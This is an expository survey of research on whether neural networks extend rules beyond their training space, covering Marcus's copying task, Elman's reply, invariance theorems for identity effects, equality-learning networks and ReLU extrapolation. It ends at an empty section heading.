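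Output independence is strict only for the last set of weights. All the outputs help to shape the hidden layer, which produces the activity a, so outputs with similar histories can come to behave alike. Marcus, for example, trained a network on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan", and then gave it "John blickets", with an invented verb. The units for Mary and Susan both rose to about 0.70, well above all the others. After he trained the network on "John blickets Susan" alone, the Susan unit rose and the Mary unit fell, although more experience with that sentence would hardly make a person less willing to accept "John blickets Mary". In the copying network, the shared hidden layer doesn't help even at first, because the last output, unlike the others, has never had a target of 1.

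People have seen many numbers ending in 1 before they take the test. To give a network similar experience, Marcus first trained it to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, and then used only even numbers to teach it to reverse strings (11001 becomes 10011). The network did not reverse odd numbers correctly. Reversal moves the last digit to the front, so the first output unit had a target of 0 in every reversal example, whatever the network had learned about that unit before. People who see W X H become H X W, and H K X become X K H, readily answer C O S for S O C, though none of these three letters was in the examples. Marcus concludes that the training space for the particular rule is what matters. The experiment supports this, but it gave the network only one earlier task, so it leaves open what a network would do after learning many different rules on the same digits.

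### What Marcus concluded about minds

The copying experiment was part of a dispute in psychology. One side held that the mind manipulates symbols. On this view, the mind has variables, which are placeholders that can hold any item of some class, and operations, such as copying, that work the same way whatever the variable holds. A computer chip's copy instruction works like this, so it handles 11111111 correctly even if no earlier string ended in 1. The other side, the "eliminative connectionists", hoped that networks of simple units would make variables and rules unnecessary in theories of the mind.

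Marcus argues that people extend universal relationships, which hold for every member of a class, to arbitrary new members. To do the same, current networks would have to generalize outside their training space. He says they cannot, and concludes that "eliminative connectionist models cannot account for how we extend universals to arbitrary items".

*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), discusses relationships that also give each input its own output, which Marcus calls universally quantified one-to-one mappings. One example is the Indonesian plural, which can be formed by saying the noun twice, so that *buku* ("book") becomes *buku-buku*. Another is the knowledge that animals have young of their own species, which lets people infer that gerenuks give birth to gerenuks without knowing what a gerenuk is. Networks often handle a new input by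 treating it like a familiar group of inputs, but that does not work here because no earlier input had the output that the new one needs.

Marcus agrees that weights for copying exist, and claims only that these networks will not learn them from such examples. He does not rule out that other networks could. He wanted researchers to build networks that implement variables, and he cites several that do. He has less evidence about people than about networks. The adults in the copying task were tested informally, although he also cites an experiment in which seven-month-old infants seemed to recognize a pattern in syllables they had not heard before.

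### Elman's reply

One of the models Marcus criticized was the simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and is trained to predict the next word. At each step it also receives its previous hidden activities as input, which gives it some memory of earlier words. Marcus had trained one with 40 hidden units on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket".

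Jeff Elman, who had introduced this kind of network, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He points out that "generalizing outside the training space" can mean either handling an input with features absent from the network's training or using a familiar item in a new way. He grants that networks fail at the first and sees nothing wrong with it. People can't see infrared light, although pit vipers can detect it, and kittens raised without horizontal stripes grow up without the neurons that respond to them. He thinks a network deprived of an input feature is in the same position.

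He adds that the problem is especially severe with one-hot codes, and that these are the modeller's choice. He uses them so that the outputs can be read as probabilities, and to make the task hard by removing any resemblance between words. Real things share many features, so little of what a child meets is new in every respect. Infants who seem to generalize to novel syllables in a laboratory have probably heard all the component sounds at home.

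This is a fair warning about comparing infants with networks, but it does not explain the copying result. Marcus's copying network didn't use a one-hot code for the numbers. Its binary inputs overlap heavily, and an odd number differs from the even number below it only in the last digit. The infrared comparison is also poor, because Marcus's network had learned to copy odd numbers before it learned reversal. It could therefore respond to a 1 in the last place, but it still failed to apply reversal there.

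Elman regards the other meaning, the new use of a familiar item, as the interesting one, and he simulated it. He trained a simple recurrent network on sentences from a small artificial language that allows 1,030 sentences. He gave the words one-hot codes to show that his results did not depend on avoiding such codes. He picked a corpus of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" appeared as a subject but never as a direct object, then looked at what the network predicted after "the girl talks to". In this language, only the human words "girl", "boy", "adult", "Sue" and "Bob" can come next.

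After both 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network predicted the other human words much more strongly than "boy". After 10,000 trials it also predicted "boy", although "boy" had never occurred in that position.

Elman's explanation is that "boy" had been the subject of the same verbs as the other human words, such as "eat" and "give", and never of "terrify" or "chase", which take animal subjects in this language. The hidden patterns for "boy" and the other human words therefore became similar, so the network treated "boy" like the others. This explains how the network handles "boy" as an input, but predicting "boy" also depends on the separate weights into its output unit. Presumably the hidden pattern after "talks to" overlapped with the pattern at the start of a sentence, where "boy" and the other human words had all been targets.

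When training continued and "boy" still never appeared as an object, the network lost the generalization and stopped predicting "boy" there. Elman sees this as sensible, because some gaps in a language are real. English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice", and a learner who has heard enough sentences should treat the absence as evidence. But if the extra trials used the same 1,000 sentences (Elman mentions only "a corpus" with the gap in it), they added no evidence that the gap was real. The network would have given up a correct generalization because it went on fitting the same data. Each time the network predicts "boy" and another word follows, training lowers that prediction, as it did for "Mary" in Marcus's simulation.

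Elman shows that such networks can do more than repeat the word sequences they have seen, which Marcus had already conceded with Mary and Susan. In Marcus's terms, "boy" as an object is inside the training space, because its input unit had been active and its output unit had been a target. The task also requires only a kind of word, so any of the five human words would be correct. Copying has a different correct answer for each input, and Elman did not test it with numbers or with roses, so his reply does not refute Marcus's claim about copying.

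### Five networks and one missing digit

Twenty years later, Marcus used the copying task in an essay criticizing deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. According to *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018), many readers ridiculed it. Mitchell and colleagues thought the problem was real but "surprisingly easy to solve". They compared a plain network with four modified ones on five-digit numbers. All five were linear networks without a hidden layer, trained for 1,000 epochs on even numbers and tested on odd ones.

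| Network | What the researchers changed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | nothing | 0.99 |
| Flipped code | a digit 1 enters as activity 0, and a digit 0 as activity 1 | 0.00001 |
| Orthogonal weights | the weights must preserve lengths and angles; minus signs are dropped from the output | 0.00004 |
| Convolution | every position uses the same weights | 0.00003 |
| Single number | the five digits are first combined into one value | 0.000008 |

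The error is the mean squared difference between the outputs and the correct digits. The plain network would score near 1 if it copied the first four digits and gave 0 for the final 1, provided that the squared differences are summed over the five digits. The other four networks copy odd numbers almost perfectly, for quite different reasons.

Flipping the code makes the last input unit and its target active in every training example, since every even number ends in 0. The network has no constants, so only the weight from the last input to the last output can produce that target, and training sets it to 1. For an odd number, the last input and output are both 0, which the flipped code reads as a final 1. This would fail if each output had a constant, because the constant and the weight would receive the same corrections and each end up at about 0.5, leaving the last output for an odd number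 near 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues call flipping the code "a cheap hack", and it stops working if two digits are fixed in training.

With the flipped code, the last unit is 0 in the test inputs but never in training, so these inputs, too, are outside the training space by Marcus's definition. An ordinary network still handles them correctly. His argument covers only input units that are always 0 in training, whereas his definition also includes units that are always 1. The general claim that networks always fail outside the training space is therefore too strong.

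The orthogonal network learns from even numbers to send each of the first four digits to the matching output. Its weights preserve lengths and angles, so they must send the fifth digit to the only remaining direction, the fifth output, with either a plus or a minus sign. Dropping minus signs removes the ambiguity in sign. If two digits were missing, two directions would remain, and the constraint could not determine which digit goes where.

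Convolution, a standard method in image recognition, applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at each position in the input. The fully connected network has 25 weights, and the five leaving the last input never change during training. The convolutional network has only five weights, which form a filter five digits wide. The weight that links a digit to the output in the same position is used to copy all five digits, so the first four positions train it and it works at the fifth as well. Convolution works with any number of fixed digits as long as other positions vary, and it also works on longer strings.

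The last network first turns the digits into an ordinary number, so that 01111 becomes 15. It then has to learn only one weight, and the odd numbers from 1 to 29 lie between even numbers in its training data. Mitchell and colleagues consider this probably the only practically sensible solution, but admit that it "cheats by avoiding the central difficulty". They also say that the usual techniques for improving generalization, such as shrinking the weights or switching off random units during training, don't help. For instance, shrinking the untrained weight from the last input to the last output would only move it further from 1.

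*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) repeated the comparison between a fully connected and a convolutional network, again without hidden layers. Mitchell and Bowers trained each network on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30, tested it on the 16 odd numbers from 1 to 31, and averaged the results over 100 random starts. Both networks learned the training set perfectly. On the odd numbers, the convolutional network scored 100% and the fully connected network scored 12%.

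The 12% is probably due to lucky starting weights. If the outputs are plain weighted sums, as in the four-digit example, the network copies a final 1 whenever the untrained weight from the last input to the last output starts above 0.5. TensorFlow's default starting weights for a layer of this size lie between about −0.77 and 0.77, so this would happen in roughly 18% of runs. Other untrained weights would then make some of the remaining digits wrong, lowering the expected score to about 8%. Mitchell and Bowers don't state which starting weights they used, but 12% over 100 runs is close enough to 8% to make this explanation plausible.

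They also offer a good explanation of why people find the task easy. With ordinary binary numbers, people recognize the same 1 in different places and can see which input position goes with which output position. The fully connected network receives neither piece of information. People would struggle too if each input and output position used its own pair of arbitrary symbols and the output order were shuffled, so that "!h*7@" had to become "8j?:y". They would find it hard to extend that rule to a symbol they had not seen.

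### Does a built-in bias concede the point?

Marcus had anticipated some of these solutions. In 1998 he discussed a device that moves along a string and passes one digit at a time through a single connection. He regarded it as a disguised computer program that copies each bit until the string is empty. He considered a network that represents the whole number as the activity of one unit to be just a memory register with a copy instruction. He later made the same complaint about a model of the infant experiment, writing that its designers "have not gotten rid of the rule; they have simply hidden it". Seidenberg and Elman, who had built the model, objected that they were trying to show that the regularities in the infants' syllables were enough for a network to generalize from.

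For the single-number network, his description seems right. Copying is easy there almost entirely because of the encoding, which means the network never has to deal with separate digits. Convolution is harder to classify. The researchers build in the assumption that the same operation applies at every position, and the network learns that operation through training. Copying itself isn't built in, since the same filter can also learn to shift every digit one place to the left, which doubles the number. Convolution also predates Marcus's paper by nearly two decades, so it wasn't invented to solve the problem he raised.

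Mitchell and Bowers agree with Marcus that independent weights keep standard networks from generalizing outside their training space, and sharing weights directly removes that independence. They disagree with him about the remedy. They describe variables and shared weights as two ways of meeting the same requirement, which is that a rule should not change when one item replaces another. Marcus was right about what is needed if a filter applied at every position counts as an operation over a variable, but wrong if the term covers only explicit placeholders. The choice of definition matters little, since people using either one would predict the same results.

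In these experiments, the researchers chose the assumption after looking at the task. Mitchell and Bowers had to choose again for a second task, modelled on the infant experiment, in which a network sorts three-word sequences into the patterns ABA ("ga ti ga") and ABB ("ga ti ti"). The test sequences used only words that were absent from training. Sharing weights across positions would not help with new words, since the positions were the same as in training, so they shared weights across words instead. The network applies the same filters to every word in its vocabulary, and the filters' only input for each word is the places where it occurs in the sequence. In "wo fe wo", the word "wo" occurs in places 1 and 3, a pattern already seen in training with "ga". This network scored 100% on the new words, while a fully connected one scored 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

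The same approach works outside toy problems. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, but a network trained to detect contradictions may not learn this. Mitchell and colleagues tested one that recognized 85.9% of contradictions in a standard test set, but only 78.1% when they swapped the two sentences. After they built in by hand the assumption that order doesn't matter for contradictions, it recognized 85.7% in the original order and 85.2% in the swapped order.

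That would not trouble Marcus, who thinks people are born with the machinery for variables. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) takes this view further by proposing a memory design in which a fixed operation on strings of bits attaches an item to a role. The operation works for items the system has never stored, because its definition does not depend on the item. The paper reports no experiment on copying, and the operation would not explain how a learner that sees only a few even numbers works out that the rule is to copy.

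## Judging whether two letters are the same

A network that copies an unfamiliar digit has to switch on an output that was never a target in training. Judging whether two letters are the same avoids this problem, because the only answers are yes and no, and the training examples include both. Suppose AA, GG, LL and MM are good words in an invented language, and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones. YY should then be good and YZ bad, although neither Y nor Z appeared in any example.

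In linguistics, an identity effect occurs when a form is acceptable only if two of its parts are identical. English has a mild case in "salad salad", which means a lettuce salad rather than a fruit salad and requires the listener to notice the repetition. Tupper, in *Which Algorithms Can and Can’t Learn Identity Effects in Phonological Grammars*, reports that most people accept a new identical pair after a few such examples. Tupper and Shahriari (2016) proved in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* that a large class of learning algorithms cannot do this. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, worked out which networks, training methods and input encodings belong to that class.

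### Why YY and YZ get the same rating

Take a network with one-hot letters, which has 26 input units for the first letter and another 26 for the second. For the two test words, a hidden unit receives these totals:

- YY: p(Y) + q(Y) + b
- YZ: p(Y) + q(Z) + b

The p's are the weights from the first-letter units, the q's are those from the second-letter units, and b is the constant. No training word contains Y or Z, so q(Y) and q(Z) keep their random starting values or shrink at the same rate. A single network may rate YY higher than YZ by chance. But the average ratings over many networks with different random starting weights must be equal, because q(Y) and q(Z) come from the same distribution and training affects both in the same way.

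Tupper and Shahriari's theorem makes this argument general. Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data set D. Let τ be a transformation that changes a second-place Y into Z and a second-place Z into Y, and leaves all other words alone. Applying τ to a data set changes the words but keeps their ratings. The theorem has two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the training set as it was, which is true here because no training word has Y or Z in second place.
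2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). If someone transforms both the training words and the test word, the rating stays the same.

The proof is one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

The first step replaces D with τ(D), which is the same data set, and the second step applies condition 2. If w is YY, then YZ and YY get the same rating, so at least one rating is wrong. For learners with random starting weights, the theorem holds for the average rating.

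Such a result doesn't necessarily mean the learner is defective. If training contains only doubled letters and the learner treats the two positions alike, it must rate BG and GB the same, as anyone would expect. Rating YY and YZ the same is more troubling only because people see a difference between them.

The theorem confirms that the network in the one-hot successor task cannot match held-out numbers to their successors. If 47 and 72 are both held out, then over many runs the network must answer 48 as often for 72 as for 47. The theorem does not explain why the network scored below chance.

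### Which networks and codes meet the conditions

The second condition is harder to establish. In an ordinary feedforward network, the input vector w enters only through the product Cw, where C is the matrix of first-layer weights. Suppose swapping Y and Z multiplies w by a matrix T. A network with weights C and input w then computes the same output as one with weights CT⁻¹ and input Tw, because (CT⁻¹)(Tw) = Cw.

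Brugiapaglia and colleagues show when two such networks stay matched throughout training. For the first network, the slope for C is the error signal times wᵀ, the input written as a row. For the second, it is the error signal times wᵀTᵀ. The weights stay matched if Tᵀ equals T⁻¹, meaning that T is orthogonal and preserves lengths and angles. The starting weights must also have the same distribution before and after multiplication by T. Independent draws from a bell curve centred on 0 meet this condition for every orthogonal T. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) makes the same point about gradient descent and adds that an arbitrary linear transformation of the inputs would change the course of training.

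The swap is orthogonal if the letter codes give Y and Z vectors of the same length that overlap equally with every trained letter. The overlap of two vectors is found by multiplying them unit by unit and adding the results. One-hot codes meet both conditions, since their vectors all have the same length and the overlap between any two different letters is 0.

| Letter code | What the swap does | Training methods that the proof covers |
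|---|---|---|
| One-hot | exchanges two units | gradient descent, Adam |
| Perpendicular vectors of length 1 | reflects the space | gradient descent |
| Distributed, with shared units | usually changes lengths or angles | none that applies here |

Adam is a variant of gradient descent that gives each weight its own step size, so the proof for Adam covers swapping units but not general reflections. The theorem still holds if either method shrinks the weights by penalizing the sum of their squares. It also holds for any number of layers and units, because the proof puts almost no restriction on what the network does with Cw. The theorem assumes a loss without kinks, and ReLU has a kink at 0, but this had no visible effect in the experiments.

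Most distributed codes fail because Y shares active units with some trained letters and Z shares them with others. Brugiapaglia and colleagues have one result for arbitrary codes, but it requires that only one setting of the weights minimize the loss. That can't hold in this task, because some weights can change without affecting the network's output for any training word.

They also state a version of the theorem for recurrent networks, which read the two letters in turn using the same weights. The proof seems to have a gap. It exchanges the second letter's pattern as though that pattern were independent of the first letter's, but the shared weights make the two dependent. YY produces the same random pattern twice, while YZ produces two different ones, so the rest of the network could tell the words apart if it had learned to compare patterns. Tupper and Shahriari had listed weight sharing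 among the changes that can help with such tasks. So when recurrent networks fail to distinguish YY from YZ, that is an experimental finding and doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Results with letters and handwritten digits

In both papers, each training set had the 24 words AA, BB, ..., XX, rated 1, and 48 random mismatched words from the same letters, rated 0. Each experiment ran 40 times. The networks had one to three hidden layers, with 256 to 1,024 units per layer in Tupper and Shahriari's paper and 256 in Brugiapaglia and colleagues'.

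| Letter code | Tupper and Shahriari | Brugiapaglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | YY and ZZ about 0.3; other new words 0.3 to 0.5 | ratings near 0.5, with no pattern |
| Perpendicular vectors | not tested | no pattern |
| Distributed | YY and ZZ above 0.5, but YZ and ZY just as high | YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY |

The first two rows match the theorem's prediction. Brugiapaglia and colleagues drew the perpendicular vectors at random for each run. These vectors are especially informative because, unlike a one-hot code, they give practically every unit some activity for every letter. All the input weights were therefore trained, and the networks still could not extend the rule.

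In the third row, the theorem makes no prediction and the two experiments disagree. Brugiapaglia and colleagues gave each letter three active units out of 26. With 24 letters in training, any given unit had about a 95% chance of being active for at least one of them. A network may have learned to treat a match on unit 8 or unit 20 as evidence that the letters are the same, and YY contains three such matches. Tupper and Shahriari allowed any combination of the 26 units, but shared units were evidently not enough for their network to succeed on new letters. They also used a different activation function and training method, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

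Even in the better result, the networks did not come close to giving YY a 1 and YZ a 0. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide whether a higher average counts against Marcus's thesis that such rules require variables. They also tested LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory that can keep or discard earlier information. The distributed code helped LSTMs less, and with more than one layer it no longer consistently gave a lower test loss.

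In a second experiment, Brugiapaglia and colleagues replaced letters with images of handwritten digits. One network learned to recognize all ten digits and turned each image into ten probabilities. A second network received the probabilities for two images and judged whether they showed the same digit. It was trained on 2,400 pairs made from 80 images of the digits 0 to 7, so 8 and 9 were new to it.

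The researchers varied how long they trained the first network. After 12 epochs, when it did best on new images, its output for a digit was close to a one-hot code. After one epoch, its output was much noisier and spread some probability over other digits. Both versions did extremely well on new images of the digits 0 to 7, but the second network judged 88 and 99 better when it received the noisy output, and one hidden layer worked best. This is good evidence that the code matters, because the digits and the task stayed the same.

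### Ordinary networks that learn equality

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) obtained much better results with ordinary networks. They represented each item as a vector of random numbers, in which no unit stands for a particular item or property. In the simplest experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units received two vectors of ten numbers each. The two vectors were identical in half of the pairs. The test used 500 vectors that never appeared in training.

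The network was above chance almost immediately and nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. To show that suitable weights exist, Geiger and colleagues also wrote a solution by hand. For each position i in the two vectors a and b, one hidden unit computes ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) and another computes ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ). The output adds them all up, which gives

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

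The sum of the absolute differences is 0 for two copies of (0.3, −0.8), and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for (0.3, −0.8) and (0.5, −0.1). The network answers "same" whenever the sum is below some threshold. The same weights would work for one-hot letters, giving 0 for YY and 2 for YZ, but gradient descent cannot find the weights for Y and Z.

No threshold can perfectly separate identical pairs from different ones. Geiger and colleagues prove that if such a network accepts any identical pair, it must also accept some pairs that differ very slightly, because its output changes continuously with its input. Their test is unlikely to reveal these errors, since two random vectors of ten numbers are rarely that close. The network may have learned to detect very similar pairs rather than identical ones, and Geiger and colleagues allow that it may only simulate equality.

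They attribute their success to having no units that stay at 0 throughout training. They agree with Marcus that networks fail when a test item switches on such a unit, and object only to his extending this conclusion to networks in general. But their explanation is incomplete, because Brugiapaglia and colleagues' random perpendicular vectors also had no such units, and the networks trained on them still failed. The number of trained items relative to the number of units explains both results.

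In a 26-unit code, 24 perpendicular training letters span 24 of the 26 dimensions. Y lies entirely in the other two, about which the network has learned nothing. In Geiger and colleagues' ten-unit code, any ten random training vectors will almost certainly span the whole space. If they do, every new vector is a combination of them, and the only linear transformation that leaves every training vector unchanged is the one that changes nothing. No swap then satisfies the theorem's first condition.

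This also suggests how to make the random vectors fail. With at least 26 units and only 24 trained letters, some directions remain unused however the letters are encoded. Brugiapaglia and colleagues choose two perpendicular vectors α and β from those directions and prove that the network must give (α, α) and (α, β) the same average rating. One could object that the test is unfair because such vectors usually do not represent letters. Still, the proof gives reason to expect that Geiger and colleagues' networks would do worse if they trained on a handful of long vectors.

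### Pretraining and harder versions of the task

Geiger and colleagues tried harder tasks and measured whether pretraining, an earlier round of training on something else, made them easier. They usually pretrained the item vectors. They gave each vector up to ten arbitrary yes-or-no properties, such as "blue" or "not blue", and trained a separate network to predict those properties. This training also adjusted the vectors, so they came to encode them.

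| Task | Network | Examples needed | Effect of pretrained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two items the same? | one hidden layer | over 1,000 | faster learning, more so with more properties |
| Continue a sequence as ABA | LSTM | tens of thousands | no clear benefit |
| Do two pairs match in being same or different? | two hidden layers | over 20,000 | reduced to somewhat over 10,000 |
| The same task, reusing a trained equality network | one layer, applied three times | under 2,000 | slightly faster learning |

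These numbers are averages over 20 runs at the best of many settings, so they measure what such networks can achieve rather than their typical performance.

In the sequence task, the network was trained only on correct sequences made from 20 items. It then had to start with an item from a new vocabulary, produce a different one and return to the first. A softmax output would have failed for the same reason as in the one-hot successor network. Geiger and colleagues therefore had the network output a vector, using the same units for all items, and took the item with the nearest vector as its answer. The network still needed many passes through the same 380 sequences and fitted them long before it could handle new items.

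In the third task, the network judges whether two pairs match, which they do if both contain identical items or both contain different ones. A network with a single hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples. In the last experiment, Geiger and colleagues took a network already trained on simple equality and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It did better than chance with no training on the new task.

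It shows that a learned equality judgment can serve as a component. However, the researchers connected the components by hand, which gave the network the structure of the task. They acknowledge this and suggest that future networks might learn to combine their parts.

### Building the comparison in

*Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) tests networks that contain difference units, each of which computes |x − y| for one position in the two vectors. The weights into these units are fixed, so the network only has to learn that any activity in them means "different". Two ReLU units in an ordinary hidden layer could together compute the same value, as in Geiger and colleagues' hand-written solution.

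The task was to decide whether two binary vectors were equal. Networks trained for 20 epochs on three quarters of the pairs, and all fitted the training data.

| Length of vectors | Plain network | Difference units beside the inputs | Difference units beside the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 65% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 64% | 100% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. For vectors of length 10, the best design reached 100% when trained on only a tenth of the data. The plain network reached 68% when trained on 95% of the data, although the abstract gives the network's maximum as 61%. It scored 50% to 52% even when the test vectors had appeared in unequal training pairs, so unfamiliar vectors were not its main problem.

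Using five hidden layers raised the plain network's accuracy from 55% to 61%, but widening the hidden layer did not help. These comparisons used vectors of length 3. Only eight such vectors exist, so the training set had about six equal pairs, which is very few for learning a general rule.

The results for longer vectors are harder to reconcile with those of Geiger and colleagues, who attribute the failures in this line of work to codes in which units stand for separate properties. In a large sample of random binary vectors, every unit is on about half the time, so neither their argument about silent units nor the invariance theorem explains a score of 50%. Near-misses don't explain it either for vectors of length 100, because two random vectors differ in about 50 places. The plain networks had thousands of training pairs, more than Geiger and colleagues' simplest network needed. The remaining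 differences include binary rather than continuous values, repeated rather than fresh examples, and a fixed training recipe rather than a wide search for the best one. Running Geiger and colleagues' search on the binary vectors would help show which of these differences matter.

Difference units also suit one kind of comparison much better than others. When the task was to detect whether one vector was the reverse of the other, the best design scored 58%, because each unit compared the wrong two positions. Difference units would probably also fail on the original letter task with one-hot codes. The units for Y and Z would be inactive throughout training, so their outgoing weights would remain untrained. The network would then process YZ much like a word whose two letters match, and it might accept both YZ and YY.

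### What people and animals bring to the task

Tupper and Shahriari did not know whether anyone had run their exact letter experiment on people, so they relied on related studies in which speakers of Hebrew and learners of artificial languages extended identity rules to new sounds. Adults in the letter task would already have seen Y and Z many times, and would recognize the second Y as the same letter as the first. A one-hot feedforward network has no information about which letter in the first position matches which letter in the second. Similarly, Mitchell and Bowers's fully connected copying network had no information about which input digit corresponded to which output digit.

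Evidence from animals and young children complicates the claim that judging equality requires a mental symbol for "same". Geiger and colleagues report in their review that bees learn identity relations from a few trials and that newborn babies are sensitive to them. Yet preschool children struggle with a seemingly similar matching task, and great apes succeed at it only after special training or long experience with language. If learning identity relations proved that an animal had the symbol, bees would have it, and having it would not explain why the matching task is so hard.

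Geiger and colleagues think gradual learning fits this evidence better. Pigeons, crows and baboons can apply "same" and "different" to new objects, but they need hundreds to tens of thousands of trials, do better after training on more varied objects, and still make mistakes. Like the network that reused its equality judgment, chimpanzees with earlier training on simple equality can match pairs of pairs, while untrained ones cannot.

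People typically learn a rule about sequences from dozens to hundreds of examples, while the LSTM needed tens of thousands. Geiger and colleagues suggest that perception and evolution give people something like pretraining. They may be right, but in their own experiments pretraining brought no clear benefit on ABA, the task closest to the infant studies that began the dispute.

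## Predicting values beyond the trained range

Encoding the input as a plain number avoids the problem of untrained input units, because the single input unit is active in nearly every training example. The network's prediction for a larger number depends on how the learned curve continues past the largest training example.

### Copying a single number

In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to output the number they were given, then tested them on numbers outside the trained range. Each network had one input, three hidden layers of eight units and one output, and trained for 10,000 steps on numbers between −5 and 5. The researchers trained 100 networks with each of 14 activation functions and 100 with none, and tested them on every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. The table gives some of the results. A network that always answered 0 would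 have an average error of 500.

| Activation function | Shape | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU6 | a ReLU that stops rising at 6 | 494.59 |
| Tanh | an S-curve that levels off at −1 and 1 | 493.65 |
| ELU | levels off on the negative side only | 142.83 |
| ReLU | 0 for negative totals, then a straight line | 83.63 |
| Softplus | a smooth version of ReLU | 37.60 |
| PReLU | a straight line on each side, with a learned slope for negative totals | 14.66 |
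| None | a single straight line | below 0.0001 |

The first two rows are consistent with networks whose output levels off. A network that copied inputs correctly between −5 and 5, but output 5 for anything above that range and −5 for anything below it, would have an average error of about 495. The tanh networks did slightly better, which fits an output that levels off between 6 and 7.

The outputs of the ReLU and PReLU networks continue in straight lines beyond the trained range, but with the wrong slope. If the slope beyond 5 and −5 is s instead of the correct 1, the average error is about 495 × |1 − s|. By this estimate, the ReLU slopes were off by 0.17 on average and the PReLU slopes by 0.03. A few badly trained networks among the 100 could account for much of either average.

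Two ReLU units are enough to copy every number exactly, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Suitable weights therefore exist, but training usually did not find them. The network without an activation function succeeds because it can only compute ax + b, and any two training examples determine a and b, so it cannot fit the training data with a wrong rule.

Outputs also levelled off when the input number was an instruction. Trask and colleagues trained an agent to reach a square on a small grid at a specified step, between 5 and 12. When instructed to arrive later than that, the agent still arrived at step 12.

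### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

With one input x, the hidden unit ReLU(2x − 6) is 0 up to x = 3 and then rises with a slope of 2. Every unit in the first hidden layer has at most one such bend. Past the outermost bend, each unit's output is either 0 or a straight line, so the weighted sum of these outputs is also a straight line. With several inputs, the same happens along any ray from the origin. Further layers add only finitely many more bends.

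This leaves open how far out the last bend lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about it for a network with one hidden layer that trains on squared error. Their proof idealizes the training: the layer is infinitely wide, the starting weights are random with a particular scale, and the steps are infinitely small. (Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime.) Let f be the trained network, v a direction and t the distance from the origin. As t grows,

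[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → βᵥ

for every h above 0, where βᵥ is a fixed slope. It depends on the training data and on the direction. The slope comes within ε of βᵥ at a distance of order 1/ε, so halving the remaining deviation takes about twice the distance.

Xu and colleagues tested this by training networks with two or four layers on more than 2,000 combinations of data sets and settings. For each network, they fitted a straight line to the outputs along each of 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training region and extending outward for ten times that region's size. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix that it was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. Either figure means that the outputs were nearly straight. The evidence that they straighten "almost immediately" is a little weaker, because a curve confined to the start of such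 a long stretch would barely lower R².

Suppose a network trained on x² between −1 and 1 continues beyond 1 in a straight line, with the correct slope at that point, which is 2. For x > 1, it then outputs 2x − 1 instead of x².

| x | x² | 2x − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

A straight line can't follow a sine wave either, because a sloping line eventually leaves the range from −1 to 1 and a flat line doesn't oscillate. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on quadratics, cosines and square roots, using inputs within 1 of zero, and tested them on inputs up to 10. The networks extrapolated none of these functions well. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which has corners but is linear along every ray from the origin.

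Xu and colleagues found that a network extrapolates when its activation function resembles the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh if the training range was wide enough, and cosine networks extrapolated cosines, although cosine units are hard to train with many inputs. Networks with the activation function x² extrapolated quadratics with two layers but not with four, because squaring three times in a row gives polynomials of degree up to 8. In all these cases, choosing the activation function required knowing the target's shape first.

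### When the straight line is the right one

If the correct rule is linear, the network's straight-line predictions are an advantage, but the line still needs the right slope. A second theorem by Xu and colleagues covers rules of the form g(x) = β·x, a weighted sum of the inputs with no constant. Under the same idealizations as the first theorem, the trained network converges to g everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training region contains a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin.

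A box of training inputs meets this condition if it surrounds the origin, but not if it contains only positive inputs. With one input, ReLU(x) equals x for every positive number and 0 for every negative one, so positive examples alone can't distinguish it from the rule "answer x". An ordinary linear model needs much less from its training data because it can't bend at 0.

In the experiments, the inputs had 1, 2 or 32 dimensions and lay within 5 or 10 of zero in training and within 20 or 50 in testing. The error was small when the training inputs covered all directions. It was much larger when Xu and colleagues restricted some training inputs to a single sign or held one constant. The final digit was also constant in the training data for Marcus's copying network. As an example of similarly limited data, Xu and colleagues describe a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

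Trask and colleagues' copying task seems to meet the condition, because the rule is linear and inputs from −5 to 5 cover both directions. Yet their ReLU networks had an average error of 84. The theorem applies to infinitely wide layers, but their layers had eight units. Xu and colleagues generally used at least 64. Width probably explains part of this error, but the two experiments also differ in depth and training method.

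### The successor function on plain numbers

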